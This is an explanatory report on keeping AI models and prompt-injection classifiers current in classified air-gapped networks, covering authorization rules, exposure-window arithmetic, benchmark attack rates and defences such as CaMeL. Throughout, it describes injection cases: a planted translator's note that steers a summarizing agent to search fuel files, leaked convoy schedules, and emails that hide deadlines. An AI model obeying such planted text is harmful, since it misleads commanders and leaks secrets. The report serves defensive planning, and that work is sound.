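4. An administrator inside the enclave recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against a copy of the vendor's public key that arrived earlier by another route.
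5. The engineer loads the files in the separate test environment and repeats the most important tests there.

Transfer filters can make a document safer by taking it apart and rebuilding it without hidden content, but they can't do this with model weights. A filter can't determine what any one of the billions of numbers does, and changing the numbers would invalidate the signature. The enclave's staff therefore have to rely on knowing who sent the weights and on testing how the model behaves.

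Some formats for saving a model can contain code that runs when an administrator loads the file. Courtney lists this attack, called model serialization, among the threats in the 2025 defence act. An enclave can avoid it by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels.

File size can limit which fixes a ship receives at sea, though it makes little difference in a classified cloud region with fast links. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights is about 140 gigabytes and would take about six and a half days to send over a satellite link of 2 megabits per second with no other traffic. A classifier with 100 million weights would take about 13 minutes, and a new system prompt would arrive almost at once. The crew might install the classifier at sea and collect the model on a drive at the next port.

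### Installing it and keeping a way back

The team first gives the new version to a few users and leaves everyone else on the old one. It watches for failed tool calls, unexpected refusals and a jump in alerts before adding more users. If a server has room for only one model, all its users have to stop work during the replacement and switch together.

After installation, the engineer puts the bakery newsletter into the live system and checks that the classifier raises an alert. This catches simple mistakes, such as an administrator installing the new classifier but leaving the old one switched on. The team then records which version each server is running, because any server missed in the update is still vulnerable.

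To go back to an old model, the team needs its weights and the system prompt, alert thresholds and tool settings that worked with it. If the official approves the rollback plan together with the update, administrators can restore the old model at night without waiting for another decision. But the old model will still follow the translator's note, so the plan should state which tools to switch off if the team restores it.

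### The 30-day target

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the department could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

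The memo also lists ATOs, testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth went further in a speech that month and said barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

The available dates suggest that the department has not reliably met the target on its unclassified network, but they do not show whether it has met it on classified networks.

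| Network | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, level 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Arrived eight weeks after commercial customers got it |
| GenAI.mil, level 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Still only promised on 31 August 2026 |
| Secret and top-secret | Models from eight companies | No public delivery date when the department announced the agreements in May 2026 |
| Classified systems using Claude | Replacement by other vendors' models | About 90 per cent complete after 189 days, against a deadline of 180 |

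The Gemini case has the clearest dates. Commercial customers got the model in February and GenAI.mil users in April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, dates the Pentagon's announcement to 27 April. Before that, defence users had a preview for several weeks. If the preview counts as deployment, the department may have come close to 30 days.

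Karen Dahut, the head of Google Public Sector, was pleased to be "only eight weeks behind". She told Nextgov that Google can accredit its products faster than competitors because it separates government users by software within its commercial cloud instead of building separate data centres. Her explanation is plausible, though she was promoting her company's product. If she is right, Google would probably lose much of this advantage on an air-gapped network, which needs physical separation.

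ChatGPT took longer to reach GenAI.mil. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported in mid-June that OpenAI expected it to launch in early July, but it arrived on 31 August. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that it ran version 5.4 Terra and that 5.6 Terra would follow "soon". Forty-seven days before the launch, OpenAI had published test results for GPT-5.6, which it trained against GPT-Red's injections. The best-known results are for a variant called Sol, so they may not apply to Terra.

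Less information is public about the classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* names the eight companies, but Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, wrote that it was unclear when their models would be available. Edwards, citing Defense One, writes that GenAI.mil already hosted these companies' products at levels 6 and 7 by July. That is hard to reconcile with Stanley's remark in the same article that the department was "looking at" taking the portal to higher classification levels. The article may confuse the portal with the May agreements.

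The removal of Claude gives a rough idea of how fast the department can replace a model on classified systems when its leaders insist. The department set a 180-day deadline on 5 March, and the work overran it. But Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that Palantir's Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". Changing vendors involves new contracts and new software connections, so installing a new version from the same vendor should take less time.

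The target covers model releases but not urgent security fixes. A vendor could deliver each new model on time and still let its injection classifier fall a year behind. Thirty days would also be slow for a serious flaw, since OpenAI needed only one business day to fix the ChatGPT Agent attack chain. A contract could set a separate, shorter deadline for filters. It should measure the vendor's delivery and the department's approval separately, so that vendors don't lose business because of the department's delays.

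### Continuous authorization

The department set three conditions for continuous authorization in a 2022 memo. The team that runs the system must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend it against attacks, and build its software through an approved development process that protects the supply chain.

AI models don't fit these conditions well because the vendor trains the weights in its own data centres, outside the department's development process. The team can check the package and the model's behaviour, but not the training. For prompt injection, monitoring also has to cover what the agent reads and does, and a team that records risk scores but never reviews them would have a weak claim to be monitoring.

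In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, Kroger (2026) argues that officials make systems less safe when they hold back an imperfect improvement. If the system in use has 100 vulnerabilities and the new build has 90, he would install the new build. Kroger is an executive at Rise8, which has a commercial interest in faster government software delivery, but his argument works well for ordinary patches and for many classifier updates. It is weaker for a replacement model, because nobody can count a model's weaknesses. The new version might resist the translator's note but fail against an attack that the old one resisted. An official can still apply his reasoning by comparing the two versions' overall results on the same tests.

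### Reciprocity

Under reciprocity, an official accepts another organization's assessment instead of repeating it. FedRAMP, the government's shared programme for assessing cloud services, works this way for unclassified data. Claude's approval for levels 4 and 5 came through FedRAMP. Hegseth's January memo calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity" within the department.

The official who reuses the results still has to decide whether they apply to their own system. Suppose two commands run the same model version with the same classifiers, but one command's agent can only read files while the other's can also send messages. The second command can reuse the first's results on how often the model obeys planted text, but it has to test for itself what the agent might send and to whom.

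In practice the services seldom have to accept each other's work. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that monitors aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would evaluate it from scratch and would have no duty even to read the Air Force's results. He proposes that a standard package of documents, including adversarial test results, accompany each model. For prompt injection, the package would need exact version numbers and the attacks themselves, since the next official could not learn from a single pass mark what the model had resisted. The attacks may be classified, so the package might not reach everyone who runs the model.

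Courtney also proposes a joint board with three speeds of approval. Chatbots and document summarizers would go through automated checks in 72 hours. Intelligence aids that one service had already certified would take 15 days, and weapons would get the full review. But the agent in the port case was summarizing documents when it opened the fuel files. The files an agent can open and the places it can send them are a better test of its risk from injection than the type of job it does.

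### The 2025 replacement for the risk framework

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operate. The department complained that the old framework relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, an official at Navy Installations Command said the biggest hurdle was getting people to think of security as a continuous state rather than a three-year approval.

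The DOD CIO's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, lists continuous monitoring, automation, reciprocity and controls inherited from shared services among its principles. It also allows a cybersecurity provider to connect a new system only partly, with isolation, new sensors and a further risk review. A command might use this to give a small group of analysts a new model on an isolated part of the network while it finishes testing.

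An operator can't tell from the construct's name which changes are allowed, and a press release can't cancel an existing instruction. The operator should therefore get a written answer from the authorizing official on whether Instruction 8510.01 still governs the system.

### Updates approved in advance

Antivirus updates are a useful precedent. Vendors release descriptions of new malware, called signatures, far too often for an official to review each one. NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, calls for automatic updates to malware protection under the organization's own change rules. It also accepts that testing simple signature updates may be unnecessary or impractical.

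A list of known injection phrases closely resembles a signature file. A retrained classifier does not, since retraining can change its score for every document it reads. An official could still approve classifier updates in advance if they met conditions such as these:

- the update changes scores, patterns or thresholds, and leaves program code and permissions alone
- the vendor's signature is valid
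- the new version catches every attack in the enclave's own test set and stays below a set rate of false alarms
- administrators can restore the old version within an hour
- the official hears about each update and can suspend the arrangement.

With these conditions in place, the engineer could install the retrained classifier the day it passed her tests. The replacement model would still need its own evaluation. In his January memo, Hegseth also told programme managers to require modular systems whose parts other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. If the department enforces this, a command could replace a weak classifier without waiting for a new version of the whole product.

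A vendor's safeguards may sit in more than one place. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* mentions safeguards in both the model and the platform, but does not specify who may change the platform safeguards or how quickly. An operator should settle both points before an attack, while there is time to amend the authorization.

### The risk of a bad update

Faster approval can mean less testing. Department policy, not statute, requires much of the testing, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive it. An official who hears that delay is an "operational risk" may also feel pressure to approve. In the January memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be reasonable for a planning tool with no access to secrets, but it's harder to defend for an agent that can open convoy schedules and send messages.

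A fast route can also carry a malicious update. Signatures prevent an outsider from replacing the vendor's file on its way to the enclave, but they don't help if an intruder is already inside the vendor's systems. In 2020, investigators found that Russian hackers had put a backdoor into SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

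Honest mistakes can do as much damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection data, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Customers who had chosen older versions of the program received the file anyway, because their settings did not apply to detection data. An enclave that approves classifier updates in advance should therefore include small files, as well as new software, in its staged rollout.

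Regression tests, which repeat old tasks to see whether an update has broken anything, would catch a file that crashes every machine but may miss a rarer fault. If an update fails in one session out of a hundred, a pilot of 50 sessions has about a 60 per cent chance of showing no failures. A pilot of 300 sessions would reduce that to about 5 per cent. Neither pilot is likely to expose a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase.

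The enclave can limit the harm by keeping the old classifier running beside the new one for a few weeks and reviewing any document that either flags. An intruder who had weakened the new classifier would still have to get past the old one. Analysts would have to read more false alarms, and the old classifier would still miss the translator's note, but the update could not remove protection the enclave already had.

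## What a frozen version costs

While staff test and authorize a fix, the enclave keeps running the old model and classifiers, and the attack keeps working about as well as it did on the first day. The harm from freezing a version depends largely on how long this period lasts and how many attacks arrive during it.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use until a working fix runs in the system concerned. If the stages follow one another, it is a sum:

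exposure window = detection + reporting + repair + testing and authorization + transfer + installation

The table gives assumed lengths, in days, for an attack that the vendor first notices on its commercial service.

| Stage | Commercial service | Enclave | What can lengthen it in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | The vendor can't watch the traffic, and each local team sees only its own network |
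| Reporting | 1 | 1 | A reviewer has to approve anything that leaves |
| Repair | 3 | 3 | A sanitized report may omit something the vendor needs |
| Testing and authorization | 1 | 22 | Staff repeat the tests locally, and the official may need to decide |
| Transfer | 0 | 3 | The files cross by a controlled route |
| Installation | 0 | 6 | Staff update each server, often in stages |
| Total | 8 | 38 | |

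In this case the enclave benefits from the vendor's commercial monitoring, so it loses time only in the last three stages. An attack that appears only inside the enclave can also add weeks or months to detection and reporting.

If nobody detects the attack, the later stages never begin and the window stays open. A general upgrade might still happen to close it, because a model trained against many injections can resist some that its makers have never seen. A frozen version misses that chance, and where detection is weak, routine upgrades may be the only thing that stops some attacks.

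Enclaves can also fall behind on system prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 12 dated releases of Anthropic's official prompt for Claude Sonnet and found that each revision added or removed 1,319 words on average. That count covers every kind of edit, so it doesn't show how much protection an old prompt lacks.

### A worked example

Suppose attackers get planted text in front of an agent three times a week. The text works 95 per cent of the time before the fix and 10 per cent afterwards. The commercial service gets the fix on day 8, and the enclave gets it 30 days later. These inputs are all assumptions, but the two success rates are based on results OpenAI reported for fake chain-of-thought attacks on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

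On the commercial service, about 3.4 attempts arrive before the fix, and 3.26 succeed. Another 12.9 arrive over the next 30 days, and 1.29 succeed, for a total of about 4.5 successes. In the enclave, all 16.3 attempts target the old version, and about 15.5 succeed. The second row of the table gives the results if the enclave waits a further 180 days instead of 30.

| Period | Attempts | Expected successes, commercial service | Expected successes, enclave |
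|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 16.3 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| 188 days | 80.6 | 11 | 77 |

The expected number of extra successful injections per day of delay is the number of attempts per day multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. Here that is 3/7 × 0.85, or about 0.36, so roughly one extra injection succeeds in the enclave every three days.

The number of attempts is the least certain input, and no agency appears to have published it for a classified network. One poisoned file can also produce many attempts if many agents read it. An operator who doubts the figure of three a week can substitute another, because the totals are proportional to the number of attempts. At three a year, the 180-day delay would lead to about 1.3 extra successful attempts.

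### Benchmark rates and field rates

The success rates in the example come from tests, which don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's rate of 3.77 per cent for indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol covers attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and isn't the probability of a breach in a working product.

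Testers often give participants advantages that attackers in the field would lack. The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Competitors saw the conversation before they wrote their injections and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An outsider who plants text in a trade newsletter knows neither the conversation nor the required action. Dziemian's team therefore treats the results as an upper bound for attacks that the agent completes in a single turn.

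The rate also depends on whose attempts the testers count. In the competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that count includes beginners' failed drafts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which the same model failed 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38 per cent and 99 per cent. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones achieve little. The expected totals in the worked example do not require independence, but an estimate of the chance of at least one success does.

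The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replayed 456 combinations of task and attack that had worked on a simple command-line agent, and only 22.4 per cent of them worked again in two commercial coding tools.

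The choice of attacker can change how models rank. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions against comparing different vendors' models on tests that use Shade, Gray Swan's attacking model, because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models. Rankings also differ between tests of the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's own tests found Terra, the variant promised for GenAI.mil, slightly harder to attack than Sol, but Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports an outside benchmark in which Sol was the most robust of the three variants.

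Attacks could succeed less often against a classified deployment than in any of these tests, because attackers know less about it, or more often, because it may lack the vendor's outer safeguards. To estimate how much risk waiting adds, an operator needs to test both the frozen version and the newer one with the enclave's own tools and prompts.

### How much newer versions improve

The worked example assumes a newer version that resists the attack far better. Comparisons of successive versions from 2026 show that this is common but not guaranteed. In the table, Schneier's figures come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 and give the chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues' figures give the share of attacked runs in which an AI judge found that the injection had influenced the agent.

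| Older and newer version | Older | Newer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 5.5% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | 26.3% | 12.6% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 17.6% | 41.9% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The second row is surprising because OpenAI reported six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection test. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was publishing a competitor's score. But both findings could be right, because direct and indirect injections are different attacks. If so, an enclave that stayed on GPT-5.5 might have lost little protection against planted documents, at least of the kinds in that benchmark.

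With the Gemini rates in place of 95 and 10 per cent, a 30-day delay would prevent about three successful attacks. With the GPT-5 rates, the same delay would allow nearly two additional successful attacks. The newer Gemini model was much better at ordinary tasks, so an official who judged by usefulness alone would have approved the more vulnerable version. Nguyen's team found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the real work. It finished the user's task in 94 per cent of attacked runs, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

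Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks Anthropic probably removed some training on these attacks because it encouraged dishonesty. Opus 5 followed 57 days later, and its *System Card* (2026) lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains.

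Anthropic also said that its safeguards closed the gap between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in practice. That may not be true on a classified network, because the monitor on Claude Gov cannot block anything. For browser agents, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Without safeguards, the rate was 50.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9 per cent for Mythos Preview. The model version therefore matters much more to an enclave that has only the weights than to a commercial customer with the safeguards switched on, who might barely notice which version is running.

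Some tests can't detect a difference between versions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update, four releases from GPT-5.3 Instant to the August edition of GPT-5.6 Sol all scored at least 99.8 per cent on known injections in connected apps. Yet GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacking model, could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5 that the company tested it on. An official who saw only the injection scores might conclude that an upgrade was pointless.

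The same update shows that a model's name may not identify its version. In August OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July release under the same name. An enclave's records need the release date as well as the model's name, or staff could apply test results from one set of weights to another.

### The disclosure effect

The disclosure effect is that attackers learn what to try on an old version when a vendor announces that a new one resists a particular kind of attack. In its July announcement, OpenAI identified the fake chain of thought, the older model it worked on and how often it succeeded on that model. Someone planning an attack on a system that still ran GPT-5.1 could have started with that technique and skipped months of experiments.

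The attacker also has to know which version the target runs, and press reports sometimes reveal it. Vincent's source said that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil launched with version 5.4 Terra, and GPT-Red reportedly broke nearly all models up to 5.5. Knowing both facts is of limited use to an attacker, because OpenAI kept GPT-Red and most of its attacks private. OpenAI had also used earlier attacking models to train each production release since GPT-5.3, so 5.4 already had some protection from that training.

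Vendors tend to time disclosure of attacks around updates to their hosted products. OpenAI published its demonstration of the resignation email after it had sent a retrained model to all Atlas users. That is a responsible order for a browser whose users all receive the update, but it does not protect an enclave whose older model might follow a similar email.

If the vendor said nothing, researchers could not check its claims, and officials in the enclave would not learn that their version was weak. Secrecy might not last either, since another group discovered the fake chain of thought independently. After its competition, Gray Swan gave each participating vendor the attacks on that vendor's models and gave the full set to British and American government testers. It published only 95 attacks, which had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model in the competition.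 A vendor could similarly warn its classified customers before a public announcement.

How much an attacker gains also depends on whether attacks carry over from one version to the next. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaks, observed that attacks on older Grok models often worked on newer ones with little change, but did not measure how often. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of attacks carried over between versions of Google's Gemma models. Both studied requests for harmful content, so the figures may be different for planted instructions. If most attacks carry over, upgrading removes little danger, so freezing the version does less harm. If few do, an attacker has to tailor the text to one version, which gives an enclave a good reason to keep its version secret.

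### Delayed patches in ordinary software

Conventional software has a similar problem. After a company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new files, find the lines that changed and work out how to attack unpatched machines. Administrators of closed or fragile systems often patch late, because they have to test the change or can't interrupt a service.

Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008. Nearly three months later, the Conficker worm, which exploited that flaw, got into the French navy's internal network. Press reports at the time blamed a USB drive and said some fighter aircraft could not take off because crews couldn't download their flight plans. In March 2017 Microsoft patched another flaw, and 59 days later the WannaCry worm used it to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. WannaCry's attack code came from leaked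 American hacking tools, not from studying the patch, but machines with the March patch were still protected.

AI is likely to shorten the time between a patch and a working attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An enclave's AI system contains plenty of ordinary code, such as the program that connects an agent to a shared drive, and patching that code late is becoming more dangerous.

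The comparison with model weights is imperfect. Two differences make a late model update somewhat less harmful than a late patch. An attacker can't compare two closed models line by line and has to send text to both to see how they respond. Also, a good patch usually removes a software flaw completely, whereas the new model in the worked example still failed one time in ten. On the other hand, an administrator can't patch a model's weights piece by piece.

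### The case for keeping an old version

#### Stolen data has no easy way out

An agent on an air-gapped network can't send a stolen file to a web address, as a browser agent on the internet can. The attacker also may never learn whether the planted text worked, and without that information can't improve the next attempt. This is good reason to expect fewer successful thefts than a commercial test would predict.

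However, data can still get out by some routes. The logistics officer in the earlier example unknowingly sent the convoy schedule to a supplier. In 2008 a worm on a USB drive spread through classified American military networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote two years later that the worm had created a way to move data to servers under foreign control.

An attacker can do harm inside the enclave without getting any data out. Only 11 of the 56 attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark are designed to steal data. Many of the others corrupt files, create administrator accounts or disable protections on the machine. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a planted email makes an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The same trick could remove a report of mines from a briefing on a convoy's route, and the harm would happen when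 a commander relied on the briefing.

An attacker also does not always need feedback from the target. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control network had no internet connection. It carried its own instructions and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Its makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. An attacker can similarly rehearse on the commercial edition of a model, though the results may not transfer to a government edition such as Claude Gov, which differs from the commercial Claude.

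A frozen version has an advantage that grows over time, because vendors withdraw old models from sale and attackers can then no longer practise on them. Nguyen's team lost access this way when Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku before they had finished testing it. But an attacker may have saved working injections while the model was still on sale, and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely.

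An operator can account for the air gap by counting only the successful injections that could do harm. If one in ten could, the 30-day delay in the worked example would lead to about one harmful injection out of the eleven that succeed. The 180-day delay would still lead to six or seven harmful ones.

#### A fixed version can be studied in depth

A team that runs the same model for two years can learn which documents cause it to make errors, set alert thresholds accordingly and collect a long list of attacks that work against it. Each replacement makes part of that knowledge obsolete. For a small team with no AI specialist, a familiar model with known faults may be easier to defend than a better one that nobody on site understands.

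Nobody has shown that such a list can ever be complete. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If competitors had been running out of weaknesses to find, the line should have flattened. Some of the later successes may have been reworded copies of earlier ones, but a defender has to stop those too. The list does help a team build filters for the weaknesses on it, if the team has time.

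Outsiders also study a version that stays in service, while the vendor's researchers usually move on to newer models. After a few years, the enclave's team could be the only defenders still working on the frozen version.

#### New versions can be worse

The Gemini and Opus 4.8 results show that this danger is real. Tests of other safety properties have found similar setbacks. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that an update could make a model more or less safe, depending on whether the harmful request came as text or with an image. An upgrade can also improve one defence and weaken a related one. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect injection, but says it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker could exploit that by planting a fake note from a commander.

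These results are a good reason to test each new version and sometimes skip one, but a weak reason to stop upgrading altogether. A unit that kept Opus 4.7 because 4.8 did worse would have been right in June 2026, but by August 4.8 was the wrong successor to compare it with. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer who skipped 5.6 would soon have had another candidate to test.

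Newer models also have skills that an attacker could abuse. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at a set of long hacking scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If planted text took control of an agent built on such a model inside an enclave, it might find and exploit flaws in neighbouring servers that an older model would have missed. An upgrade could therefore make successful injections rarer but more damaging.

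Suppose an upgrade cuts the success rate of injections from 20 per cent to 10 per cent but triples the average harm of a successful one. The enclave's expected harm would rise by half. For an agent that can only read a few folders and write a summary, the extra hacking skill probably adds little harm, so the lower success rate should decide whether to upgrade. For an agent that can run commands on a server, the official needs to know both how often injections would succeed against each version and what that version could do afterwards.

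## Protecting the system while no fix is available

In the port case, the vendor needed three weeks to retrain its classifier and four months to release a better model, and the enclave's own testing came after that. The command still wanted summaries of foreign documents during those months. Its staff couldn't repair the model, but they could change what it read, which tools it had and who checked its actions.

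### Emergency measures

A sensible response starts with the narrowest measure that stops the attack and goes further only if that fails.

| Measure | Cost to the mission | Who can probably order it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a tool or data source | Analysts do that part of the work by hand | Duty officer or system administrator |
| Require human confirmation | Staff time, and delays when nobody is available | The manager responsible for the system |
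| Add a local filter rule | Some harmless documents wait for a person to check them | Administrator, under the local change process |
| Switch to another authorized model | Unfamiliar errors and possibly worse answers | Authorizing official, unless the ATO already names a standby |
| Suspend the agent | All the work goes back to people | Duty officer for one session, commander for the whole service |

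The last column is an inference from ordinary change rules, so a command should confirm these powers in its incident plan.

In the port case, an administrator could stop the agent from searching the shared drive and let it read only the documents an analyst selects. The model would still follow the translator's note, but it could not search for fuel stocks. Analysts who wanted to compare the newsletter with older reports would have to find and attach those reports themselves. The administrator could also block all foreign newsletters, but those may be the documents the analysts need most.

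OpenAI similarly advises users of its Atlas browser to limit the accounts the agent is logged in to and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A command can send its users the same advice immediately, since it requires no change to the system.

Human confirmation works only if people have time to think. If the enclave's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day and each check takes 20 seconds, staff would spend about 11 hours a day approving them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If the command required confirmation only for searches outside the selected folders and for messages that leave the unit, there might be 60 checks a day, which would take 20 minutes in total. The confirmation screen should show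 the exact search or message, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing explanation for it.

A local filter rule might hold back any document with a translator's note. If one document in a hundred has a genuine note, an enclave that processes 20,000 documents a day would wrongly hold back 200 of them. A narrower rule could match only notes that mention searching or opening files, but the attacker could avoid it by changing a few words. The filter should withhold documents only from the agent, so that analysts can still read them.

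A standby model from another vendor may ignore the note, since attacks tailored to one model don't always work on another. The engineer can check by replaying the saved task on it. Even if it passes, the standby needs its own system prompt, tool settings and test results, and it may be vulnerable to attacks that the usual model resists. Suspension will probably be quicker for a command that has never tested its standby.

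Suspending the agent is the right choice when nobody can tell which tool or document the attack used, or when the agent could do serious harm before a person could intervene. The command then needs enough people who still know how to do the work without it.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the documents

Some defences limit what any text in a document can make the system do, so they don't depend on recognizing an attack. The best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It extends the dual-LLM pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans the work and another reads the documents.

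CaMeL would handle the port task as follows.

1. The planning model sees the analyst's request and a description of the tools, but none of the documents. It writes a short program to open each of the sixty documents, have it summarized, join the summaries and save the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A quarantined model reads each document. It may obey the translator's note, but it has no tools and can only return text.
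4. The interpreter stores this text where the planning model can't read it. It tags the text with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies.

The program contains no search for fuel stocks, so the agent never makes one, however persuasive the note is.

The tags deal with a different danger, which is that planted text can leak secrets without changing the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without tags, in which planted text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply that the plan was already going to send. With tags, a policy could stop anything derived from a secret file from going to a foreign partner.

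CaMeL needs no new weights, so an enclave's operators could build it around a frozen model version. But it changes how the whole agent works, and the authorizing official would probably want to review it, so it is best installed before an attack.

### CaMeL's results and costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided the benchmark's tasks among several cooperating agents. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran CaMeL on the original tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used the banking tasks and tested CaMeL with its policies on and off.

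| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models, policies off | 0.2%, against 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |

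In each test, CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks. The loss of useful work varied much more, largely because of policies. In the banking test, policies prevented few extra attacks because separating the plan from the documents had already defeated most of them. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack required an action that would never appear in the program. An enclave that holds secrets has more reason to accept the loss of work from policies than this benchmark suggests, but it should try them on its own tasks first.

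Old models gain the most security from CaMeL. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.5 per cent with it, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. They caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Old models also tend to lose more useful work, because the planning model has to write a correct program before it sees any data. With CaMeL, task completion fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, compared with an average of 21.6. An enclave with a frozen model version therefore stands to gain the most security from CaMeL, but will probably also lose the most useful work.

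CaMeL also needs more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. Tokens are the pieces of words that models process. A server that was already busy might handle only about a third as many tasks.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

The protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the summarizing agent passes its summary to a second agent that sends out briefings. The second agent treats the whole message, including any planted instruction the summary has picked up, as its user's request. In their tests of CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that every attack that still succeeded worked this way. They stopped all of these attacks by sending instructions and document text through separate channels, so that the second agent's planning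 model never read the text. An operator who adds a second agent to an approved system should check how the agents communicate.

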